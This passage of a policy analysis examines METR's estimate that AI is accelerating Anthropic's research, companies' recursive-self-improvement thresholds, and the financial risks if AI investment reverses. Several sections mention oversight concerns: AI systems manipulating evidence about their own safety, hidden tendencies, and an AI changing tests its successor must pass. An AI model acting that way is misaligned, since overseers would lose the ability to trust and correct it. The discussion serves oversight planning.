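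Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The company needs a growing amount of labour to keep up the new pace, while its human staff grows at about the old rate. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be roughly tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. Ten people working for one day would achieve less than one such researcher, because they would have to coordinate.

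The first two steps are easy to test. The table starts from the assumption that software accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress, then changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Progress doubles, AI causes all of it, labour and experiments count equally | 6.3 |
| As above, but AI causes 80% of the acceleration | 3.7 |
| As in the first row, but labour counts three times as much as experiments | 3.4 |
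| As in the first row, but experiments count three times as much as labour | 39 |
| Progress is 1.4 times as fast, and AI causes 80% of the acceleration | 2.0 |

With METR's all-developer figure, a twofold uplift would be enough to double progress, and people in METR's survey reported at least that much for the value of their own work. If experiments matter much more than labour, even the twelvefold uplift from the Slack polls would not double progress.

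The third step is even more sensitive. Suppose software efficiency used to triple each year, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep the same pace. The uplift required in the first row then rises from about 6 to 14 after three months, 32 after six months and nearly 170 after a year. Nobody at Anthropic claims an uplift close to 170. If AI labour did cause the acceleration, it became the main cause only recently, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than the example assumes, or labour matters more than Cotra supposes. METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 fits the first explanation.

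Cotra remarks that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement gives her estimate little support, since other reasonable assumptions give anything from 2 to more than 100 and METR gives the staff polls almost no weight. Her general point that uplift exceeds the acceleration it causes is more secure, because it always holds in this model. An official who hears that researchers work ten times as fast should therefore not expect models to improve ten times as fast.

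Cotra then argues that better models will speed up the researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation assumes the feedback is already above the threshold in the economic model. METR's data show a faster pace over one year, but not how the pace will respond to the next generation of models.

### A late reasoning boost or the start of compounding

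The best rival explanation appeared after METR's report, in a comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best score on the public index had started rising about twice as fast once before, in mid-to-late 2024, when developers were introducing reasoning models, which they train with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor but at different times.

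Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should have a different cause, when Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. The industry's best scores are not rising at four times the original rate, as they would be if the two speed-ups had added to each other.

This account would also help explain METR's lower figure for all developers. OpenAI had already sped up during most of the comparison period, so pooling the companies includes part of the acceleration in the baseline. Pooling also affects revenue growth figures. In a May post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But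 OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold throughout, so the total accelerated largely because Anthropic's share of it grew.

METR partly agrees about the beginning of the acceleration, since it attributes a large part of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI. It disagrees about the present, for reasons that Anthropic redacted. Its finding on training compute does not settle the dispute for outsiders either, because total compute could have grown at its old rate while the share used for reinforcement learning rose. METR could have checked this because it had separate figures for reinforcement learning, but readers cannot.

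Older doubts about Anthropic's index also apply to the estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. Naam used a Claude model to try to put the Mythos score on the public scale. In September he also found no improvement on real research tasks at OpenAI. The company's later figures, in which agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, weaken that conclusion if the tasks are comparable. The Mythos analysis also suggested that an unusually large training run might have caused a temporary jump. METR saw the compute figures and rejects faster compute growth as the cause of the year's acceleration, but tuning to benchmarks could still have inflated the measured acceleration.

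### Forecasts before and after the report

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimated in April that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. thezvi reads METR's result as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's R&D index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

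Todd's dates depend on the shape of a curve with very few public data points. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the curve must flatten somewhere, but the rise from under 1% to 26% does not show where. The last tasks may also be the hardest to hand over. Claude could lead 90% of the work while people still decided what was worth building, which would count as human-directed compounding under the definitions used here.

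OpenAI's figures can be interpreted in a similar range of ways. In September the company reported that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI still aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The milestone makes it less likely that the change is limited to Anthropic, but no outsider has examined OpenAI's data as METR examined Anthropic's.

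In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of specialists and people with a good forecasting record. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. Respondents answered in April and May, before METR began its assessment. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

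The two groups are also predicting different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI could automate most research at a software company years before it met that standard in law or teaching. But if automated research would soon make AI better at everything else, as those who expect an explosion believe, different definitions alone could not explain a gap of two decades. The panel's median suggests that many experts doubt automated research would have that effect. METR's result gives them a reason to expect faster progress on tasks that a program can check, but it is much weaker evidence about other tasks.

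### What the result rules out

METR's estimate makes it much less likely that a plateau has already begun. Even at 1.1, the lowest figure from the alternative analyses, Anthropic's models improved at least as fast in the past year as before. A plateau within the next year also looks less likely, though this relies on the finding about bottlenecks, in which METR has little confidence. A later plateau remains possible.

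At the time of the assessment, Anthropic matched human-directed compounding. Recursive self-improvement would pass through the same stage, so the result cannot show whether the company will stay there. A one-off gain from better training methods would also produce a faster year.

These possibilities imply different amounts of progress over the next year, but a second measurement might not distinguish between them. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic will make as much progress by October 2027 as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. If the pace instead keeps rising and doubles again over that year, the equivalent will be about 2.7 years. Both figures fall within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

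More direct evidence would include how many improvements to a new model Claude found without a person suggesting the approach, and how often people overruled its choice of experiments. METR has already obtained internal documents on autonomous contributions. The assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, which is little enough work to repeat every few months at each frontier developer. Any of those companies can still refuse access or decide how much of the findings to make public.

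## Company thresholds for AI-driven research

Nobody is obliged to act on METR's estimate. Whether a developer takes extra precautions when AI speeds up its research depends largely on its own safety policy, in which it sets a threshold and describes what it will do on reaching it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published such thresholds for AI R&D. Anthropic's has had the hardest test, because the company told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

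### Three definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. It has to compare the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D and the fastest rate it has sustained without them over at least three model generations.
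- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so "effective compute" grows 9-fold. At twice the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling the researchers' productivity.

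Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recalls that OpenAI wrote in 2023 that an AI improving itself could cause a burst of progress too fast for people to react to. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set two levels for this risk. A model is "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. This could be shown by an agent that is better than human research scientists, or by a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. At High the company must tighten security, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards. But OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite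 the framework, so the 2025 version is a weak guide to what it would do now.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also sets separate levels for speed and automation. The first covers models whose use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The second covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Google's governance bodies judge the evidence. The company then calls for stronger protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, and for a documented safety case before large-scale use, including inside Google.

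These differences matter to a government that wants to rely on company thresholds. An acceleration factor of 1.9 is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2 but far below OpenAI's 2025 threshold of 5 for Critical. If the pace of progress doubled every year, going from 2 to 5 would take about 16 months. The companies also measure acceleration from different baselines, so two developers reporting the same factor might not be progressing equally fast.

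### Who decides at Anthropic, and what follows

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve the risk reports, decide what to do about development and deployment, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who answered METR's report, according to ETV Bharat. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers.

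Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will fund unconventional security research, test its models for hidden tendencies, and try to find more ways around its own safeguards than participants in its bug-bounty programmes can. It will also publish the results and have at least one outside expert review them.

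Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole than it promises to do alone. It says a developer should be able to argue convincingly that no insider, including the chief executive, and no outsider, even a leading state, could steal its models or use them to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

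The company must still delay in one case, when it has developed or is about to develop a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence will be hard to get because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The duty to delay is therefore likely to lapse just when several companies are near the threshold and the risk from a race is greatest.

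### The case for flexible commitments

Anthropic's policy previously had a much simpler trigger. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a risk threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will be needed.

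The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, adds that the earlier commitments were less binding than they looked. Anthropic had always been able to revise them and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. This makes the change less of a reversal, but it also means outsiders had been relying on a trigger that Anthropic could remove.

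The competition argument is sound, but every developer can make it, and if all of them do, none will pause. It therefore supports a rule that binds them all. Anthropic agrees, and writes that third parties should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. The argument from ignorance is weaker for the acceleration threshold, because a company can publish its baseline, its current pace and the calculation that connects them without knowing which safeguards will work.

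### The threshold from February to November

The first risk report under the new policy, also from February, put the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D at "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Besides the faults in the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An argument with gaps like Anthropic's would be a poor basis for a decision if the margin of safety were smaller.

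In April Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold, after readers had questioned its wording about doubling the rate of progress, and called the change minor. By August the margin had shrunk. The company's best task-based tests of automated R&D had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, and the company kept its rating of "low" with less conviction. It then revised its position several times within three months.

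| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Leading indicators point to an acceleration of less than 2 |
| September | System card | No sustained doubling |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | It might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has noticed an acceleration too late before |
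| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-authored by an AI system, gives the successive wordings of the prospectus. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying the technology site Gizmodo, describes the same change in wording between 2 and 10 November.

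On 6 November, before Anthropic reached the same conclusion, Cotra argued from METR's findings that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR had called this only plausible for the July models, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed it.

The last two entries in the table are compatible, because one concerns a single released model and the other concerns the company's future progress. Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. If the company declared the threshold met because of progress it expects, but held that none of its current models had crossed it, it would be unclear whether this requirement applied. The Trust can request an outside review in any case, but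 Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. METR did review the section on automated R&D, but its review came out in November, almost four months after the date at which the report assessed the models.

On 5 November McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace, its position relative to the policy and new safety measures. Five days later Anthropic first disclosed that it had met the threshold, in a few sentences of a share prospectus. It said that it was still assessing the data and implications and that further reports would follow. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

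### Choosing a baseline

Much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had met the threshold comes from the baseline. As an invented example, suppose its models' scores normally rose by 10 points a year, once rose by 13 points a year over three model generations without much help from AI, and now rise by 19. The current pace is 1.9 times the normal rate but less than 1.5 times the fastest earlier rate. The policy requires a doubling of both, so scores would have to rise by 26 points a year.

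METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing the past year with Anthropic's whole earlier record. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained stretch of that record, which can only give the same result or a lower one. So the observed data alone do not establish that Anthropic met its own standard. Cotra's reading depends on treating "about twice" as close enough, or on expecting more acceleration.

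Someone also has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI. If that faster progress lasted for three model generations, it would count as part of the baseline. In the invented example, a baseline of 14 points a year would raise the threshold to 28. A company could therefore move its threshold without changing its policy, by revising its view of what caused past progress.

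A fixed and published baseline would prevent this. Anthropic could state the dates of the period, the models it includes and their scores. The company would find it harder to do the same for the rate it would have expected without AI, because nobody can observe that rate.

### Noise near the line

In Anthropic's example of effective compute, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to annual growth of 27-fold to about 470-fold, and the threshold of 2 corresponds to 81-fold. A measurement this uncertain can show that progress has sped up, but not whether the company has crossed the threshold.

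Repeating the measurement makes it more likely that a company will appear to have crossed the threshold when it hasn't. Suppose the true acceleration stays at 1.9 and a company takes four independent measurements a year, each with a standard error of 0.3, roughly what METR's interval implies. Each measurement has a 37% chance of coming out at or above the threshold of 2, and the chance that at least one of the four does is 84%.

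Requiring two such results in a row lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 31%, but delays a true alarm by at least three months. A single result could be enough to trigger better logging and an outside review, which would cost little if the alarm were false. A halt to training would be far more expensive and might justify waiting for the second result. A company that uses one threshold for all its responses has to accept the same error rate for each.

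### Waiting for proof, or acting on a forecast

Even with exact measurements, confirming a sustained change takes time. If a company judges its pace by the average of the past 12 months, and the pace suddenly rises from 1 to 2.5 times the baseline, the average reaches 2 only after eight months. In those eight months, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in 20. If the pace rises to exactly 2, the average takes the full year to reach 2. OpenAI's 2025 condition that the speed-up last several months causes a similar delay.

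Anthropic avoids this lag by allowing itself to act on forecasts, as it did in November. But nobody outside the company can check the result, because it has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw such forecasts, but they were among the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment. Relying on a forecast also gives the company more room to choose when the threshold is met, because it can wait for stronger evidence or decide that it already has enough.

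The company had several interests at stake in this choice. On 10 November it also set the price range for its shares, which valued it at up to about $1.02 trillion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is generally very critical of Anthropic, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which would have been a reason to disclose the threshold early. Investors may also have welcomed the news. In a video for investors, described by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown explained "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less compute. A multiplier of 4 means that 25 units of compute do the work of 100. Anthropic expects that Claude will be able to find multipliers by itself, and that their number will then grow "faster and faster".

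The company presented the same expectation to investors as a competitive advantage and to safety researchers as a reason for precaution. The determination may still have been right, but an outsider cannot tell how much each consideration influenced it, and a company under different commercial pressure might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. An evaluator with access to the forecasts could at least record them as they are made and later compare them with the results.

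### Measures that take longer than the warning

Anthropic declared that the threshold was met less than three months after stating that its acceleration was below 2. Some of the protections appropriate to that threshold take much longer to put in place. Anthropic considered moving its most sensitive work to networks cut off from the outside world, but became sceptical that this was feasible within one to two years. It noted that powerful AI might arrive in the same period.

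If the pace of progress doubles from its baseline over a year, a trigger set at double the baseline comes a year too late for a measure that takes a year to build. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its policy, writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger lighter versions of the same measures, but it has not yet defined any such thresholds.

The company acted before the trigger was met. It had launched its unconventional security projects by early April. In its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before the determination, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights better. On 30 November Amodei described a delay until January, highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. He also reported that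 the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

This record is evidence of Anthropic's willingness to act early, but only weak evidence that the threshold works as a trigger. The company began the most burdensome step, the delay, while its official position was still that it had not met the threshold. Planners elsewhere could learn more from that order of events than from the threshold's wording. They could start slow work at the first plausible signs and reserve the trigger for steps that a company can take within weeks.

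### Routine development or self-improvement

Like the threshold in the economic model, Anthropic's acceleration condition concerns the speed of research, regardless of who directs it. The company could meet the condition while people still chose every experiment. If compute were short, it could also fail to meet the condition even after AI had taken over all those choices.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started an initiative on how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* covers this distinction and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. One advantage of basing safeguards on how a company arranges its research, rather than on the pace of that research, is that an inspector can observe the arrangement directly. For instance, the inspector could check whether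 an AI system can start a large training run without a person's approval, whether it can change the tests its successor has to pass, and whether that successor then takes over the same role.

Anthropic already has a rule of this kind, which requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the current rate of progress. The rule is easier to apply than the acceleration threshold because it doesn't need a baseline or an average over a year. The word "fully" weakens it, because research would no longer count as fully autonomous if a company kept one employee to approve each step, even if nobody there understood the project any more. An inspector would therefore have to check how often the employee rejected a proposal and whether they had enough time and information to do so.

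## Financial authorities and the risk that AI investment reverses

While the developers' thresholds concern progress that is too fast, financial authorities have paid more attention to the risk that AI will earn less than investors expect and the boom in data-centre building will end abruptly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in trouble, has estimated how much this would reduce economic output. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system and decides how much extra capital banks must hold against them.

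The end of the AI boom would do wide damage because so much growth now depends on it. In November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described a world economy "standing on one leg", according to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026). The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. This forecast already assumes that AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so the IMF's downside scenarios describe something worse than a gentle slowdown.

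### The IMF's scenarios

In October 2025 the IMF modelled a moderate fall in AI shares, and it restated the result in *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). Its October 2026 scenarios are more severe. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) gives the losses from a collapse in AI investment. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes two more scenarios, one in which AI works but its suppliers can't keep up and one in which it raises productivity without much inflation.

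| Scenario | Assumed shock | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate correction (2025) | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | World growth 0.4% lower |
| AI correction (2026) | AI productivity or profits disappoint; investment falls sharply and share prices plunge | World output 1.1% lower by 2028, US output 1.8% lower |
| Supply bottleneck (2026) | Chipmakers and others cannot meet demand; inflation and interest rates rise | Slower growth at first, productivity gains later |

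Press accounts disagree about how much the AI correction would reduce output. 凤凰网 reports that it would take up to 1.3 percentage points off growth in 2028 alone. A reduction of that size would leave output at least 1.3% lower by the end of the year unless growth had been unusually strong before, which is hard to reconcile with a total loss of 1.1%. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) puts the loss at 0.4% by 2028, which may reflect lower investment without the fall in shares. None of these accounts gives the size of the fall in share prices, so readers cannot scale the estimates to a larger or smaller crash.

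A loss of 1.1% spread evenly over 2027 and 2028 would lower growth by just over half a point a year, to slightly under 2.9% in 2027. This helps explain why Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, thinks a global recession unlikely even then. But the IMF also estimates that a longer war in the Middle East, with oil above $130 a barrel, would take half a point off growth in 2027. If the two effects simply added up, growth would fall to about 2.4%. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that several such vulnerabilities are now more likely to cause trouble at the same time.

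### How losses would spread

When share prices fall, households feel poorer and spend less, and businesses invest less. Borrowing makes this worse. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40% of their own money when the shares fall by 20%. Lenders may then force the investor to sell, which pushes prices down further. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) noted a substantial increase in this kind of borrowing.

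Debt also pays for a growing share of the data centres. In two years, the share of new investment-grade bonds issued by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, rose from under 1% to 10% (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). They were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank of England puts AI debt already issued by October at about $450 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*), which presumably includes smaller borrowers. Those borrowers may be weaker than the hyperscalers, which an executive at the rating agency Moody's says entered the boom with plenty of cash. In October, investors marked down the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI.

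Many of the companies also finance one another. A hyperscaler invests in a developer, which uses the money to rent the hyperscaler's computers. Suppose the hyperscaler owns a $10 billion stake in the developer, has borrowed $20 billion to build data centres for it and expects $5 billion a year in rent. If the developer cannot sell enough AI, the stake loses value and the rent stops, but the hyperscaler still owes the $20 billion. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jason Wu of the IMF calls this combination of losses a "triple whammy". In November, Georgieva put the total of such deals at slightly more than $1 trillion, two-thirds of it funded by debt. The IMF's $1.4 trillion and $1 trillion figures may rest on different definitions, and the gap between them shows how hard these obligations are to count.

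Private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks, is even harder to track because the loans rarely trade and have no public price. A fund can keep reporting a loan's old value for months after the data centre it financed has lost its main tenant. Banks lend to many of these funds, so part of the loss could reach a bank that has never dealt with an AI company.

If AI investment fell, the countries that make the hardware would lose exports. Almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing equipment comes from Taiwan and South Korea, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. On 13 October, when investors across Asia sold AI shares, its main share index closed 5.5% lower. Because production is so concentrated, a blockade or earthquake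 in either country could also stop construction in the US while demand for AI was still rising.

### Spending and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after first-quarter earnings. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune), and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE).

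The developers' revenue is much smaller and less certain. In September, Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both figures are unaudited and project a recent pace over a full year, so neither company had earned that much in 12 months. The two figures total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the planned spending.

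However, a data centre lasts several years, so one year's revenue doesn't have to cover the full cost of that year's construction. Suppose the four companies invest $725 billion a year for five years and must recover each year's investment over five years with a 10% return. They would need about $191 billion a year for each year's investment, and about $956 billion a year once they are paying for all five. The developers' $135 billion would have to grow about sevenfold to match this, or 48% a year for five years.

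Hyperscalers also earn money from other customers and from their own products, which lowers the revenue they need from developers. Electricity and staff costs raise that amount, and developers cannot pass on everything they earn to hyperscalers. Even so, the example suggests that lenders should worry more about developers' revenue growth stopping than slowing. OpenAI's revenue has recently grown much faster than 48% a year, so the investments could still pay off after a marked slowdown. If developers' revenue stopped growing, it would cover only 14% of the amount needed.

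The commitments also extend far beyond 2026. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6% of economic output a year.

### Signals of a plateau

Most of the evidence that could warn a lender of a plateau has another possible explanation.

| Signal | What else could cause it | What would help tell |
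|---|---|---|
| Scores stay flat on a test that models are far from solving | Faulty questions, or companies keeping their best models private | Other tests and unreleased models |
| A developer delays a training run | Security work, a safety pause or late equipment | Whether the reserved computers stand idle |
| Chips or power run short | Demand growing faster than supply | The price of renting chips |
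| A developer misses its revenue target | Competitors taking customers or cutting prices | Usage and revenue across the industry |

Investors could easily have misread Anthropic's delay in training a new base model. The company attributed the delay to security work, and its models appeared to be improving faster than before at the time.

Shortages are even more ambiguous, because a boom causes shortages that can then end it. If chips are scarce and the price of renting them is rising, customers want more AI than the industry can supply. If rents fall while data centres stand half empty, demand has weakened. Power shortages can hurt lenders even when demand is strong. If a company borrows $10 billion at 7% interest for chips that lose 30% of their value each year, and then waits a year for a grid connection, it owes $700 million in interest and its chips are worth $3 billion less before they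 have earned anything. The IMF warned in October that energy constraints could weaken the AI boom (The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026).

A planner can still learn something from imperfect signals. Suppose someone gives a plateau a 20% chance, and thinks a large developer would miss its revenue target in 60% of cases if there were a plateau and 30% if there weren't. One missed target raises the chance of a plateau to 33%, and a second, independent signal of the same strength raises it to 50%. But signals are seldom independent, because one power shortage can both delay a training run and cause a missed revenue target. Two bad reports in the same month may therefore justify a closer look at lenders' exposures, but they hardly justify concluding that AI has stopped improving.

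### When markets and capability diverge

Share prices are also a poor signal of AI capability because they can fall while capability grows. In the three months before the Bank of England's November report, investors' doubts about AI companies sent major share indices down by about 4–6%, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Yet the Bank found in the same report that frontier AI capabilities had continued to grow since July.

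Better AI can reduce profits. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warns that stronger competition could cause an abrupt correction even if AI raises productivity as hoped. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of AI work for $10 each, and each costs $6 to supply. A rival releases an equally good model, the price falls to $7 and sales rise to 150 units. Revenue increases from $1,000 to $1,050, but profit falls from $400 to $150. Customers are better off, but lenders who counted on the old profit may not be repaid.

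A serious incident could also lead investors to sell. Georgieva lists cyberattacks and unsettling behaviour by frontier models among the possible causes of a fall in confidence. In that case, investors would sell because AI had become too capable to control.

Conversely, capability could stall while revenue kept growing, since many firms have yet to adopt the AI that already exists. Chip sales could still fall, and an official who watched only the developers' revenue would miss it. If data-centre capacity grows by 40% a year and a fifth of existing capacity wears out each year, builders buy 60 new units for every 100 in use. If growth slows to 10%, they need only 30, so chip sales fall by half even though the world is using more AI than ever.

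Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, suggests that AI may deliver returns later than markets expect, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. A company can go bankrupt during such a delay even if it correctly forecast AI's eventual value.

### Protection that does not depend on the forecast

The Financial Policy Committee kept its 2% capital buffer this autumn (Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026). Banks hold this extra capital in normal times, and the committee can release it in a crisis to keep them lending. Banks usually get a year's notice of an increase, whereas a cut takes effect at once, so the committee has to build the buffer before it knows whether a correction is coming. A trigger based on share prices, which can fall by 5% in a day, could work well for releasing the buffer but would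 be useless for raising it.

The protection the buffer gives depends on exposures that may be hard to see. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its buffer is £2 billion. It has lent £3 billion to companies that build data centres and £4 billion to private credit funds that lend to the same companies. If it loses 30% of the direct loans, it loses £0.9 billion, which the buffer covers. If it also loses 30% of its loans to the funds, the total loss is £2.1 billion, which exceeds the buffer. The second loss is a harsh assumption, because the funds' own investors would bear the first losses. But a supervisor who didn't know where the funds had lent would count only the direct loans and think the buffer was large enough.

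Disclosing such links is useful however AI develops. It would reveal losses if AI plateaued, and it would show which banks relied on the same few borrowers if progress continued. A stock-market listing would also require Anthropic to publish audited accounts, which lenders could use instead of leaked revenue figures.

Stress tests and bank capital are similarly robust, though banks may lend less when they must hold more capital. The Bank of England's 2025 test found that British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions became much worse than expected, according to Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears*. This result is reassuring about banks but less informative about bond investors and private credit funds, which hold much of the AI debt. On the day of its November report, the Bank also set out plans to lower capital requirements for lenders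 that operate mainly in Britain. They may have lent little to data centres, but their borrowers could still lose jobs if a market crash caused a recession.

Other policies are bets on one trajectory. A strict cap on loans to data centres would help in a plateau but could hold back useful investment if progress continued. Government guarantees for the same loans would leave taxpayers with the losses from a plateau. Interest rate decisions can also be bets. Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, argues that AI should let the economy produce more without necessarily causing inflation. A central bank that kept rates low because it expected this would have to raise them sharply if the productivity gains came late. In the IMF's bottleneck scenario, inflation rises first, even though AI eventually brings those gains.

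### Tests of very fast progress

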